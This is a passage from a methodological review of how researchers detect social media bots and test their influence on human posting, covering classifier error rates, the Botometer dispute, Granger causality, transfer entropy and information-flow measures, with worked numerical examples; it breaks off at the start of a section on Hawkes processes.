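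Labels also change over time. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser requested scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months. Among openly declared bots, 27.2% were above the 0.76 threshold on some days and below it on others, compared with 0.6% of members of the US Congress. Ng (*The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents*, 2026) followed 5,000 accounts for 150 days with BotHunter and found that about 13% changed label at a threshold of 0.75. Ng recommends a threshold of 0.70 and at least 10 days of tweets or 20 tweets per account. Stable labels can still be wrong. Some campaign accounts, like those under #capacityauction, also never post 20 times.

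Accounts with few posts cause a particular problem for research on influence. A person who joins Twitter to post in a protest hashtag resembles a throwaway campaign account, and Botometer gives both a high bot score. If bots drew new people into a hashtag, researchers could therefore mistake some of those people for additional bots.

### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 accounts use a hashtag and 10% of them are bots. A classifier correctly labels 80% of the bots and 90% of the humans.

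| | Labelled bot | Labelled human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Humans | 9,000 | 81,000 | 90,000 |
| Total | 17,000 | 83,000 | 100,000 |

The classifier flags 17,000 accounts, and 9,000 of them (53%) are human. Humans outnumber bots nine to one, so even though the classifier wrongly flags only a small share of humans, it flags more humans than bots.

The estimated share of bots is 17% instead of 10%. In general, if p is the true share, this classifier reports

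m = 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7p

A detector that wrongly labels 10% of human accounts as bots would give an estimated bot share of 10% for a hashtag with no bots. A researcher who also knew how often the detector misses bots could calculate the true share, but both error rates differ between populations, so the researcher has to measure them on accounts from the discussion under study.

It is realistic to assume that 10% of accounts are bots. For *Detecting Influence Campaigns in Social Networks Using the Ising Model* (Guenon des Mesnards and Zaman, 2018), people labelled about 300 randomly chosen accounts from each of six political discussions on Twitter and classed between 7% and 11% as bots. *What is a Social Media Bot?* (Ng and Carley, 2025) applied BotHunter to some 200 million users across seven events and classed about 20% as bots, with a high of nearly 44% for one event. The two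 figures are not directly comparable, because the events differ and the people labelling could have missed bots. But the errors of the classifier in the example would produce a gap of about this size by themselves.

The errors also distort estimates of influence. Suppose each account posts once, 5 of every 100 human posts lead another person to use the hashtag, and the bots influence nobody. The 17,000 flagged accounts will still appear to have brought in 450 people, all of whom were responding to the 9,000 misclassified humans. If the bots instead bring in 1 person per 100 posts, the total becomes 530, and 85% of this supposed bot influence is humans influencing other humans. The bias is smaller when bots post more. If each bot posts ten times and each human still posts once, the total is 1,250 and the human share falls to 36%.

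The 2,000 missed bots are counted as humans, so they distort the study's outcome, which is human behaviour. Suppose 5% of the 81,000 correctly labelled humans, or 4,050 people, post in hashtag B, and the operator sends all the bots there too. The number of users labelled human in B rises to 6,050, which is 49% higher, although no person has changed their behaviour. The same operator probably controls both the missed bots and the ones the classifier caught, so their posts will tend to rise together. A time-series study could easily mistake this for people responding to bots.

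A higher threshold mislabels fewer humans as bots but misses more bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled their accounts to match a population with 15% bots and applied the threshold of 0.76. Of the flagged accounts, 41% were human, and the classifier missed about 80% of the bots. In a population of 100,000 accounts, it would flag about 5,100, including some 2,100 humans, and miss about 12,000 bots. The accounts labelled human would still be nearly 13% bots, only slightly below the 15% in the unfiltered data. A strict threshold may therefore be reasonable for identifying bots, but it does little to remove them from the human sample.

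Newer classifiers don't necessarily do better. Ng's error table for her classifier, BotBuster, implies that it caught 51% of the bots and wrongly flagged 18% of the humans. At those rates, it would flag about 5,100 bots and 16,000 humans in the example. The rates are approximate because Ng describes test samples with equal numbers of bots and humans, but only about a quarter of the accounts in the table are bots.

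### The dispute over bot detection

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer on accounts that a person would find easy to classify, such as national politicians and bots that mostly described themselves as bots. They measured how well it separated the two groups by calculating the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.93 for American politicians and bots, but only 0.76 for German politicians and German bots. Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then checked all 27 politicians with a Botometer score above 0.76 and found one who automatically copied posts from Facebook. Most of the others had been inactive.

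They recommended that researchers check samples by hand and agreed that the fourth version of Botometer performed better. That version has a separate classifier for humans and for each of several kinds of bot, and uses the strongest result.

Gallwitz and Kreil called the whole field of social bot research "fundamentally flawed". They argued that estimating the share of bots with Botometer is circular, because a classifier needs an assumption about how common bots are before it can label accounts. The 15% that Botometer assumes came from an earlier version of the same tool. They also reported that in April 2018 Botometer classified 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later the figure was 0.4%, possibly because the developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans.

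Gallwitz and Kreil's main evidence was a manual check of accounts that other studies would have counted as bots. They inspected 109 of the flagged followers of German parties and found no bots. They also obtained the data for a study by Adam Dunn and colleagues, which had scored about 5.1 million accounts that tweeted about vaccines and flagged 197,971 at a threshold of 0.5. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled every 1,500th flagged account, 132 in total, but 11 no longer existed. Of the remaining 121, 116 were run by people and showed no signs of automation, including those of a paediatrician and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five were harmless automated accounts, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs.

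The vaccine sample is more relevant to hashtag research than the German one because all its accounts had posted about vaccines. Many of the German false positives were inactive followers, who would not appear in hashtag data.

*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) examines why classifiers with near-perfect published accuracy fail in practice. It covers 28 sets of labelled accounts, the data used to train and test most classifiers. In one of the most popular sets, a single yes/no question separated bots from humans with 98% accuracy. This seems to reflect how researchers had collected the accounts, since all the humans in that set had tweeted the word "earthquake". A classifier can learn such a quirk and score almost perfectly without learning anything general about bots. Models trained on some sets performed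 poorly on others. Hays and colleagues also cite evidence that people tend to think accounts with opposing political views are bots, which could bias the labels.

Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, answered both critiques. The group includes two of Botometer's developers. They objected that Gallwitz and Kreil had:

- judged a whole field by one classifier
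- tested it on public figures, whose accounts social media teams often manage
- changed their definition of a bot during the study, for instance by counting automatic news feeds as humans.

They replied to Hays and colleagues that a simple rule trained on one dataset will naturally do well on that dataset, so comparing it with a general classifier is unfair. They also pointed out that Hays and colleagues had tested only classifiers that learn from labelled accounts, and not methods that look for groups of accounts behaving alike. They considered the quirks in the datasets largely unavoidable, because bots come in networks, each created by one operator for one purpose.

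The objection about definitions is fair, but it can't explain the vaccine result. Even if all 11 deleted accounts and the five automated accounts are counted as bots, 116 of the 132 flagged accounts were still human. The result also doesn't require Botometer to be a bad classifier in the usual sense. In Dunn and colleagues' data, 3.9% of accounts scored above the threshold, so even if nearly all of these were human, Botometer correctly cleared more than 96% of the humans. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) defends Botometer by citing an independent test in which it was on average over 90% accurate on most sets of bots. Both findings can be true, because a classifier that catches nearly all bots can still flag mostly humans in a discussion where bots are rare.

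The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Cresci and colleagues write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem", and they recommend trying several thresholds and checking a sample of the labels by hand. Some researchers now do so. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of people who spread false news, manually examined all 272 accounts that scored above 0.4 and kept them because Botometer produces false positives. A study that reports only that it used Botometer with a threshold of 0.5 is much weaker evidence.

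Gallwitz and Kreil's stronger claim, that they had yet to see a credible malicious social bot, does not follow from their samples. Thomas and colleagues traced 25,860 fraudulent accounts in Russia, which shows that large automated campaigns existed, but they had login records that Botometer's users don't have.

### Accounts that fit neither class

Some accounts are only partly automated, so whether they count as bots depends on the definition. Guenon des Mesnards and Zaman mention "cyborgs", accounts that mostly run automatically but are managed by a person, who may have dozens of them. Under the definition that Cresci and colleagues use, any partly automated account is a bot, but a person labelling accounts by hand might see a thoughtful reply and label the account human. Leaving these accounts out would be a mistake. In *BOTTER*, Pastor-Galindo, Gómez Mármol and Martínez Pérez (2021) studied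 the weeks before the 2019 Spanish general election and judged semi-automated accounts potentially more threatening than fully automated ones.

Coordinated humans cause a different error. If a party pays 200 people to post the same hashtag at noon, a bot classifier should correctly label them human, but a study of influence would then count their posts as the public's response. Posts that Internet Research Agency staff wrote by hand would be miscounted in the same way. In testing whether campaigns move discussion, whether someone directs an account matters more than whether software operates it.

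A hijacked account is run by its real owner until an attacker takes it over and uses it in the campaign. Its age, followers and older posts still reflect the owner, so a classifier could easily label it human. A single label for the whole period, human or bot, is wrong for part of it.

These problems have led researchers to look for coordination instead of automation. *Social Bots* notes that coordinated accounts often look normal individually. Group methods measure how similar accounts are, for example in what they post or when, and cluster the most similar ones. They can catch both bots and coordinated humans, but they may also flag real activists who post the same hashtag at the same time, often because an organiser has asked them to.

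Group methods can also build in assumptions about influence. Guenon des Mesnards and Zaman found that bots reposted humans much more than they reposted other bots, while humans mostly reposted humans. They designed an algorithm that labels all the accounts in a repost network together, choosing the combination of labels that best fits this pattern. In their model, a human reposting a bot is the least likely explanation of a repost. This may help find bots, but researchers should not use the labels to measure how often people repost bots, because the algorithm is more likely to label a bot human if many people repost it.

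### Language models and the loss of data

Bots that run on language models make both kinds of checking harder. *Social Bots* reported at the end of 2023 that bot operators had begun to use language models, and the accounts that X removed in July 2026 show that such bots are now common. However, much of the evidence on how well classifiers work comes from tests on older bots. Ng tested BotBuster and its successors mainly on accounts that researchers had labelled by 2019, along with sets from Reddit, Instagram and Telegram that Ng collected in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year. The classifiers' average accuracy, between about 72% and 83% for most versions, is therefore weak evidence of how well they detect accounts run by language models.

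Some of the features these classifiers use are probably less informative now. BotBuster gave slightly more weight to posts and profile descriptions than to names, but a language model can write varied, natural posts and descriptions. In a later version, the most informative word in a profile description was "bot", which helps only with accounts openly described as automated. Ng and Carley found that bots mostly reposted, while humans replied and quoted. The network that Clemson studied only replied, so it would have looked human on this feature.

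Language models can also be used to detect bots. Ng asked two small, older models whether a bot or a human had written a given tweet. The wording of the question seemed to make little difference to the answers of the better model, GPT-2, and Ng chose a conventional text classifier instead. Current models are far more capable, so this result does not show how well they would do.

People are also unreliable at identifying bots. Ng and Carley cite research in which security students did about as well as guessing. That research concerned social bots in general, and more fluent text is unlikely to have made the task easier. This weakens the case for checking a sample by hand, which both sides of the dispute recommend. Gallwitz and Kreil's method is more reliable than reading tweets, because they looked for the person behind the account on LinkedIn, hospital websites and elsewhere. But it takes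 a lot of work, and failing to find a person does not show that the account is a bot.

Researchers have also lost much of the data they need. Botometer required an account's 200 most recent tweets and recent mentions, obtained through Twitter's API, the interface that lets software request data. Even when access was free, each access key could check only 43,200 accounts a day, so scoring Dunn and colleagues' 5.1 million accounts with one key would have taken about four months. BotometerLite, a version that needs only the profile information attached to each tweet, could process 8.6 million accounts a day. It also works on archived tweets and uses the profile as it was when the account posted.

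X ended free API access in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, and according to *Social Bots*, researchers cancelled or suspended many projects as a result. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers access to data, but Botometer's developers were unsure at the time whether this would work. Without affordable access, other researchers can't easily repeat an analysis with a different threshold, as Gallwitz and Kreil did, or look at the accounts behind a surprising result.

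Platforms have login records and other information that outsiders lack, so their labels may be more accurate. But Hays and colleagues point out that platforms keep their detection methods secret and may have reasons to misrepresent how many bots they have. Linvill could examine the #capacityauction accounts only because X had suspended them, and nobody outside the company can tell which accounts it missed.

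As a result, recent papers often analyse old discussions. Ng and Carley's 2025 paper covers events up to 2021, and Bal and Pacheco's 2025 paper uses data up to June 2022. Estimates of how people respond to bots come largely from a period when most bots reposted other people's messages, so they may not apply to bots that can hold a conversation.

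## How Granger causality and transfer entropy test for influence

Once a researcher has labelled accounts as bots or humans, the simplest data are hourly counts of each group's posts. If the bots' past activity improves a forecast of human activity, the bots may have influenced people. Granger causality, which comes from econometrics, uses regressions to test for this improvement. Transfer entropy measures the same kind of improvement in bits, and neuroscientists used it extensively before researchers applied it to social media.

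### Granger causality

Let X_t be the number of posts by bots in hour t and Y_t the number by humans. The researcher first fits a model that predicts human posts from earlier human posts:

Y_t = a₀ + a₁Y_{t−1} + … + a_pY_{t−p} + e_t

Here e_t is the prediction error and p is the number of lags, meaning how many past hours the model includes. Twelve hourly lags cover the previous half-day, the window that Smart, Watt and colleagues (2022), in *#IStandWithPutin versus #IStandWithUkraine*, chose for tweets about the war in Ukraine. The researcher then adds the bots' past:

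Y_t = c₀ + c₁Y_{t−1} + … + c_pY_{t−p} + b₁X_{t−1} + … + b_pX_{t−p} + u_t

The larger model will almost always have smaller errors, because even random numbers improve the fit a little. An F-test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

F = [(R₁ − R₂) / p] / [R₂ / (n − 2p − 1)]

R₁ and R₂ are the sums of squared errors of the two models, and n is the number of hours they predict. Two weeks of hourly data with 12 lags leave 324 hours to predict. If R₁ is 100 and R₂ is 90, then F = (10/12) / (90/299) = 2.8. If the bots' past activity did not help predict human posts, F would exceed about 1.8 only 5% of the time. Because 2.8 is above that threshold, the researcher would conclude that the bots "Granger-cause" human posts.

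The researcher should then swap the two series and test whether human posts improve a forecast of bot posts, since some bots look for popular discussions and join them. The method also assumes that the statistical behaviour of both series is stable. Hashtags gain and lose popularity, and people post less at night, so researchers usually remove trends and daily cycles before testing.

To look for displacement, a researcher could run the test separately on human posts in hashtag A and in hashtag B. The F-test doesn't show whether an effect is positive or negative, so the researcher must also check the b coefficients. If bots moved posts from A to B, the coefficients should be mostly negative for A and mostly positive for B. This pattern would not show that the same people had moved, because hourly counts don't identify users.

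### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, does not require a linear model. It is the difference between two uncertainties:

TE(X→Y) = H(Y next | Y past) − H(Y next | Y past, X past)

H is entropy, which also measures how posts spread over hashtags, but here it measures uncertainty about what humans will do in the next hour. The first term is that uncertainty when the researcher knows only the humans' past, and the second is the uncertainty left when the researcher also knows the bots' past.

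Suppose bots flip a fair coin each hour to decide whether to tweet. In each hour, humans do what the bots did in the previous hour 90% of the time, and the opposite otherwise. The humans' past does not help predict what they do next, because the bots' coin flips are independent, so the first term is 1 bit. With the bots' past, a forecast is right 90% of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.47 bits. The transfer entropy from bots to humans is therefore 0.53 bits. From humans to bots it is 0, because the humans' past does not help predict the bots' coin flips.

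Transfer entropy has no sign, so it doesn't show whether bots draw people into a hashtag or drive them out. If the humans did the opposite of the bots 90% of the time, it would still be 0.53 bits. It also depends on how unpredictable the bots are, not only on how strongly people respond. If the humans copied the coin-flipping bots perfectly, it would be 1 bit. If the bots instead repeated what they did in the previous hour 95% of the time, it would fall to 0.29 bits, although the humans still copied them perfectly. Bots that flood a hashtag at a constant rate have a transfer entropy of 0, even if they drive everyone out.

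The standard measure of Granger causality is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two models' error variances. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2009) shows that this measure is exactly twice the transfer entropy if all the variables are jointly Gaussian (normally distributed, alone and in combination). In the regression example, ln(100/90) is 0.105, so the transfer entropy is 0.053 in natural units, or 0.076 bits. The F-test can therefore find a statistically convincing effect that removes only a small part of the uncertainty.

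Hourly counts of posts are rarely Gaussian, because many hours have few posts and a few have thousands, so Granger causality and transfer entropy can disagree. Suppose people join a hashtag when bots are moderately active but leave when spam fills it. A linear regression might find no effect on average, while transfer entropy could detect the pattern. But transfer entropy is harder to estimate. Barnett and colleagues expected its significance to be hard to test too, because they knew of no general result on how the estimates vary by chance. *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio* (2012) later connected transfer entropy to a standard statistical test.

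### When a news event drives both series

Now suppose the bots have no influence. Each hour, a fair coin decides whether there is news. Bots tweet one hour after news and never otherwise. Humans respond to the same news two hours after it happens, and their activity matches it 90% of the time. The bots' activity in one hour again predicts the humans' activity in the next 90% of the time. The transfer entropy from bots to humans is 0.53 bits, as before, and from humans to bots it is 0. Without data on the news, no analysis of the two series can distinguish this case from real influence.

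If the researcher has data on the news, they can condition on it, which means adding its past to both terms:

TE(X→Y | Z) = H(Y next | Y past, Z past) − H(Y next | Y past, X past, Z past)

Once the researcher knows whether there was news, the bots add no information, and the estimate falls to 0. The news history has to reach back far enough, because news from the latest hour alone would leave the estimate at 0.53. It also has to be accurate. Conditioning on a headline count that matches the real events 90% of the time removes only about 60% of the false influence.

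| What humans respond to | TE, bots to humans | Conditioned on the news | Conditioned on a news record that is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bots (news is unrelated) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| The news (bots respond faster) | 0.53 | 0 | 0.21 |

A real study that recorded only the events journalists covered would get worse results than those in the last column, because people may also be responding to a television programme, a post in a private group or a change in a platform's ranking.

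Granger causality fails in the same way, because its regressions contain only the variables the researcher measured. Barnett and colleagues wrote that researchers can identify physical causes unambiguously only by intervening in a system and observing the consequences. But *Do News and Social Media Tell the Same Story?* (2026), a study of sentiment, describes transfer entropy as a powerful tool for "measuring causal effect".

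Shared causes can also hide real influence. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) finds that correlation between two series reduces both measures. If bot and human activity have risen and fallen together all week, past human activity already contains much of the information in past bot activity, so adding the bot data may do little to improve a forecast of human activity.

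### Measures based on the text of posts

Post counts don't capture what people write. If people start using a phrase after a bot posts it, that is more specific evidence of influence than a rise in both series. *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017) uses the cross-entropy rate to measure how well one person's earlier text predicts another's later text. The rate estimates how many bits per word are needed to describe the later text given the earlier text, so a lower rate means better prediction.

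The estimate depends on match lengths. At each word of text A, the researcher finds the shortest sequence starting there that has not yet appeared in text B. Only the part of B that its author posted before that word counts. The cross-entropy rate is then

h(A | B) = N_A log₂ N_B / Σ Λ_i

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of words in the two texts and Λ_i is the match length at the i-th word of A. Suppose a bot has written 1,024 words, including "the march starts at noon tomorrow", and a person then posts "the march starts at six tonight". The first four words match the bot's text, so the shortest new sequence from "the" is five words long. The match lengths are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 16, and the cross-entropy rate is 6 × 10 / 16 = 3.75 bits. If the bot had never mentioned the march and only "the" and "at" had appeared in its text, the match lengths would add up to 8 and the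 rate would be 7.5 bits.

Six words are far too few in practice. Bagrow and colleagues found that estimates of the entropy of a person's own text settle after about 1,000 tweets, or 10,000 words. Throwaway accounts that post two or three times produce far too little text, so a researcher would have to pool posts from many of them. Computing time used to be another obstacle. *A faster algorithm for efficient longest common substring calculation* (Smart, Ward and Roughan, 2025) describes a method that is about 10,000 times faster for texts of 100,000 words.

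Bagrow and colleagues studied 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts that each of them mentioned most, with about 30.9 million tweets in total. They estimated that an ideal algorithm could predict a typical user's next word from that user's past tweets 53% of the time. Adding the past tweets of the user's closest contact improved predictability by 1.9%, and adding those of all 15 contacts improved it by 6.9%.

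Bagrow and colleagues built two controls to check whether users and their contacts were merely writing about the same things at the same time. One replaced a user's contacts with those of a random user, and the other replaced each of a contact's tweets with a random English tweet from the same hour. Real contacts were more informative than either control. For a single contact, the same-hour tweets were more informative than the tweets of a random user's contact, so shared timing matters a great deal. But the same-hour tweets control only for what Twitter as a whole is discussing, and not for a local event, such as an electricity auction, that interests both accounts and hardly anyone else. Bagrow and colleagues conclude that information flow alone "is not sufficient evidence of contagion". Their analysis also excluded reposts, the most common way for a person to pass on a bot's message.

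South, Smart and colleagues (2022), in *Information flow estimation*, wanted a single number for the net flow between two accounts. They compared seven measures on simulated networks in which accounts copied text from each other with known probabilities. The best was the normalised net information flow:

Δ = h(T | S) / Σ h(T | X) − h(S | T) / Σ h(S | X)

S is the source, T is the target, and the sums run over all accounts X that the researcher compares with them. Dividing by the sums adjusts for accounts whose text is hard to predict from any other account's text. The measure correlated at 0.97 with the true copying probabilities, compared with 0.86 for the difference between the two cross-entropy rates and about 0.05 for a measure that ignored word order. But it got the direction right for only about two thirds of the links. All the measures did much worse when accounts wrote more than 80%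 of their text themselves, as most people probably do.

South and colleagues state that a positive value of this measure means information flows from S to T, but the printed formula gives the opposite sign. If T copies S, T's text is easy to predict from S's, so h(T | S) is low. Suppose a network has three accounts, h(T | S) is 4 bits, and the other three cross-entropy rates in the formula are each 8 bits. Then Δ = 4/12 − 8/16 = −0.17, even though information flowed from S to T. *Complex contagion features without social reinforcement* (2020) confirms that lower cross-entropy means more information flow. The researchers' software may subtract in the other order, so the published directions are not necessarily wrong. Anyone who uses the measure should first test it on two accounts where they already know who copied whom.

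South and colleagues also faced the problem of a hidden cause when they analysed news coverage of the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings. No outlet stood out as the main source. They explain that much of the new information came from the New Zealand government, whose press releases were not in their data.

### Ver Steeg and Galstyan's studies of Twitter

Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2011), in *Information Transfer in Social Media*, tested whether the timing of tweets alone can reveal influence. They first simulated pairs of users in which one influenced the other, and transfer entropy was higher in the direction of the influence. When they kept only a random fraction of the simulated tweets, the estimates dropped drastically. Twitter's free feed contained only a sample of all tweets, so they used it to find links and then searched for every tweet containing those links. They collected 3.5 million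 tweets from about 800,000 users over three weeks in 2010.

For each follower relationship between very active users, the researchers calculated the transfer entropy, or how much the timing of one user's tweets reduced uncertainty about the timing of the other's. They checked the result by counting how many links the first user had tweeted before the second did. The correlation between this count and the transfer entropy was weak (0.22), but the calculation used no information about which links people shared.

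The 20 pairs with the highest transfer entropy all consisted of promotional accounts, many of which Twitter later banned. The top two posted identical messages within seconds of each other. Automated accounts are easy to predict, especially when two have the same operator, so a very high transfer entropy is better evidence of a shared operator than of persuasion. Bots that a classifier has mistaken for people could therefore look like the people most influenced by other bots.

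Ver Steeg and Galstyan also found high transfer entropy in both directions between Marina Silva, a candidate in Brazil's 2010 presidential election, and a Brazilian news service. Neither account had reposted or mentioned the other, and they thought the debates and the election explained both accounts' activity. They suggested that prediction in both directions might help identify outside causes. This would sometimes work, but not in the example above, where bots always respond to news faster than humans do and the transfer entropy from humans to bots is 0.

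In a follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Measures of Influence Based on Content Dynamics* (2012), the two researchers tested whether the content of one user's latest tweet helped to predict the topics of another's next tweet. They represented each tweet as 125 numbers, one for each topic that a statistical model had found. Sorting such data into bins isn't practical, so they estimated entropy from the distances between nearby data points. They analysed 770 users who gave a location in the Middle East and had tweeted at least 100 times in a month.

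One of the strongest links ran between two news accounts that did not follow, mention or repost each other. The transfer entropy, in natural units, was 0.24 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. Ver Steeg and Galstyan read 288 exchanges and found that the two accounts had posted the same story in 228 of them, with the same account always posting first. They argued that if both accounts were reading the same news site, the other account should sometimes have posted first, but added that one account might be faster, for example because software posted its stories automatically. The link would then have the same explanation as one between bots and humans who react to news at different speeds.

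They then looked for ordinary social influence among 38 users who often mentioned each other. Transfer entropy from one user to another tended to be higher if the second had mentioned the first. A randomly chosen pair with a mention had a 0.648 probability of scoring higher than a randomly chosen pair without one, where 0.5 would be chance. This effect is statistically convincing but too weak to identify individual relationships. The strongest signals came from multilingual users who answered each other in the same language.

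### Bin widths, lags and short samples

Researchers must choose time bins before they can estimate transfer entropy from the timing of posts. If people respond to bots within an hour and the researcher uses daily totals, most responses will fall on the same day as the posts that caused them, and a test that uses only past days will miss them. Very narrow bins are mostly empty. Ver Steeg and Galstyan compromised by using unequal bins. They predicted whether a user would tweet in a given second from three bins covering the previous 10 minutes, the 2 hours before that and the 24 hours before that. They based these widths on how long people typically took to repost.

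In *Utility of Transfer Entropy for the Extraction of Influence Networks*, a master's thesis at Graz University of Technology, Gigerl (2019) found in simulations that the best bin widths depended on the average time between events, and that comparisons were unreliable when one actor was much more active than the other. Gigerl then analysed about 2 million hashtagged tweets from Russian troll accounts, treating each hashtag as a separate series and testing whether the use of one predicted the use of another.

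Gigerl computed transfer entropy between the 100 most common hashtags with a first bin of 1 minute and again with 18 minutes, the median time between tweets. The most influential hashtags were mostly the same, but their order changed. With the narrow bin, the Russian word for Ukraine had a higher total outgoing transfer entropy than the word for Russia (0.0227 against 0.0204). With the wide bin, Russia was ahead (0.2473 against 0.2257), and both values were roughly 10 to 12 times as high. A second experiment compared first bins of 1 and 44 minutes for 794 hashtags with 57 to 76 tweets each. About half of the ten most influential hashtags stayed the same, but only the top one of the ten strongest links appeared in both lists.

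Gigerl concluded that the first bin makes little difference to a list of influential hashtags but matters when comparing two of them. Displacement concerns particular hashtags, so the first bin matters when testing for it. The data also contained only the trolls' own tweets. With the 1-minute bin, the strongest link among the 100 common hashtags went from the Russian word for football to the word for news. This link probably reflects how the operators scheduled their posts, and it gives no evidence about whether football fans moved to the news.

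Time zones cause a related error. In data from the music site Last.fm, Gigerl expected American listeners of popular English-language artists to influence Europeans, but found much higher transfer entropy from Europe to the United States. For the singer Adele, it was about 0.012 bits from each of four European countries to the United States and 0.001 to 0.005 in the other direction. Gigerl attributes this to Europeans being awake hours earlier when an album comes out. Using equal numbers of plays from each country cut the transfer to the United States to between 0.003 and 0.004. Much of the original result therefore came from unequal activity. A bot operation that keeps European office hours could likewise seem to lead an American audience.

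Transfer entropy needs much more data as the history gets longer. If a researcher records only whether each group posted in each of the last 12 hours, there are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible histories, but two weeks of data contain only 324 examples. A regression with 12 lags of each group's activity has only 25 coefficients, which is one reason to prefer Granger causality for short campaigns. *Concentration of empirical entropy and transfer entropy for non-regular chains* (2026), in a simulation with a single series, used a history length of half the base-2 logarithm of the sample size, which would be 4 hours for 336 hourly observations.

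Short samples also make transfer entropy estimates too high. Suppose bots and humans each independently flip a fair coin every hour for two weeks. The true transfer entropy is zero, but the average estimate would be about 0.004 bits with one hour of history and roughly 0.15 bits with three. The latter is more than a quarter of the value in the example where humans copied bots 90% of the time. Ver Steeg and Galstyan subtracted an estimate of this bias, which greatly reduced the error in their simulations but did not remove it.

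### Shuffled data and multiple comparisons

Researchers commonly deal with the bias by comparing the result with shuffled data. They put the bots' hours in random order, recalculate the transfer entropy and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. Each shuffled series has the same number of posts and the same bias, but its timing is no longer connected to human activity. If only 10 of the 1,000 shuffles give a value as high as the real one, the probability of such a result by chance is about 1%.

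Randomly shuffling the bot series destroys its daily rhythm. If bots and humans are both quiet at night, the real data will show more apparent influence than the shuffled data for that reason alone. Moving the whole series forward by a random number of days preserves the rhythm. For text, Ver Steeg and Galstyan permuted the order of tweets and built artificial accounts out of random tweets. South and colleagues permuted the labels that assigned troll accounts to groups.

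Shuffling tests only whether the two series are related in time. In the news example, the real value of 0.53 bits would far exceed every shuffled value even though bots had no influence. The same-hour tweets that Bagrow and colleagues used are a better control because they preserve part of the common cause.

Testing many pairs creates false positives. Gigerl's 794 hashtags form 629,642 ordered pairs. If none of them influenced any other, a 5% test would flag about 31,500 links. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, would require a p-value below about 0.00000008. A shuffling test would need more than 12 million shuffles per pair to produce a p-value that small. Gigerl found shuffling tests helpful in simulations but didn't use them on the real data because they took too much computing time. Some of the links in the thesis are therefore probably false positives.

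The same problem arises when a researcher tries several bin widths and lags and reports the best result. With 20 independent attempts at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Attempts on the same data aren't independent, so the chance would be lower, but readers can't correct for the extra attempts unless the researcher reports them all.

### Can influence belong to one source?

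Even with unlimited data and no hidden causes, transfer entropy may not measure what its name suggests. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, illustrate this with the "exclusive or" rule. Suppose bots flip a coin each hour to decide whether to tweet, and humans tweet if exactly one of the two groups tweeted in the previous hour. Knowing both pasts lets a researcher predict the humans perfectly, while knowing only the humans' past doesn't help, so the transfer entropy from bots to humans is 1 bit. But the bots' past doesn't help by itself either. Because the information comes from the two pasts combined, James and colleagues object to describing it as a flow from the bots.

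In their terms, transfer entropy adds together unique information, which only the bots' past provides, and synergistic information, which comes from the two pasts together. They would count only the unique part as flow, but they acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way to measure it. This objection matters less for testing whether bots change human behaviour, because the humans in the example would have acted differently if the bots had. It matters more for estimating what share of human activity the bots account for.

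Testing for influence from one source at a time can miss the influence that sources have jointly. Suppose two groups of bots each flip a separate fair coin every hour to decide whether to tweet, and humans tweet if exactly one of the groups tweeted in the previous hour. The transfer entropy from each group to the humans is 0, although the two groups together completely determine when humans tweet.

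Real people don't follow an exclusive-or rule, but a weaker version is plausible. Suppose protesters move to a new hashtag only when spam has flooded the old one and an organiser has promoted the replacement, and each of these happens independently with a probability of one half in any hour. Together, the two causes provide 0.81 bits of information about whether people move. Measured separately, each has a transfer entropy of 0.31 bits, so the sum is less than 0.81. If the researcher conditions on the other cause, each has 0.50 bits, so the sum is more than 0.81. There is no single correct figure for the share of the movement that the bots caused.

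Conditional transfer entropy, which some researchers call causation entropy, is the main response to these problems. In the example with two groups of bots, it gives 1 bit for each group, detecting the influence that the ordinary measure misses. It can also remove false links. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) shows that in branching networks, transfer entropy without suitable conditioning finds many links that don't exist, while causation entropy finds only the real ones. James and colleagues accept that conditional transfer entropy detects joint influence but think it wrongly assigns that influence to single sources. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) suggests checking whether transfer entropy equals a stricter version called intrinsic transfer entropy. If it does, synergy is not a concern.

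In causal network discovery, the researcher collects many series, such as bot posts, human posts, news reports and rival hashtags, and keeps a link between two of them only if it remains after conditioning on the others. This needs a lot of data. Lee (2024), in *Identifying Influential and Vulnerable Nodes in Interaction Networks*, warns that simple estimates can be badly wrong when there are about as many variables as observations. Two weeks of hourly data provide only 336 observations. The method also can't condition on series the researcher didn't collect.

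Conditioning on every available variable would also be a mistake. Suppose bots push a hashtag onto the trending list, and people find it there and start using it. If the researcher conditions on whether the hashtag was trending, the bots' past activity no longer helps predict people's posts, so the bots seem to have had no influence even though they caused those posts. To estimate the bots' total effect, the researcher should condition on news but not on the trending list. The researcher can't make this choice from the data alone, because it depends on knowing that news affects bots and bots affect the list.

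### Hawkes processes

Some researchers avoid hourly bins by modelling the exact times of posts with a Hawkes process, in which every post temporarily raises the rate of later posts. The rate of human posts at time t is

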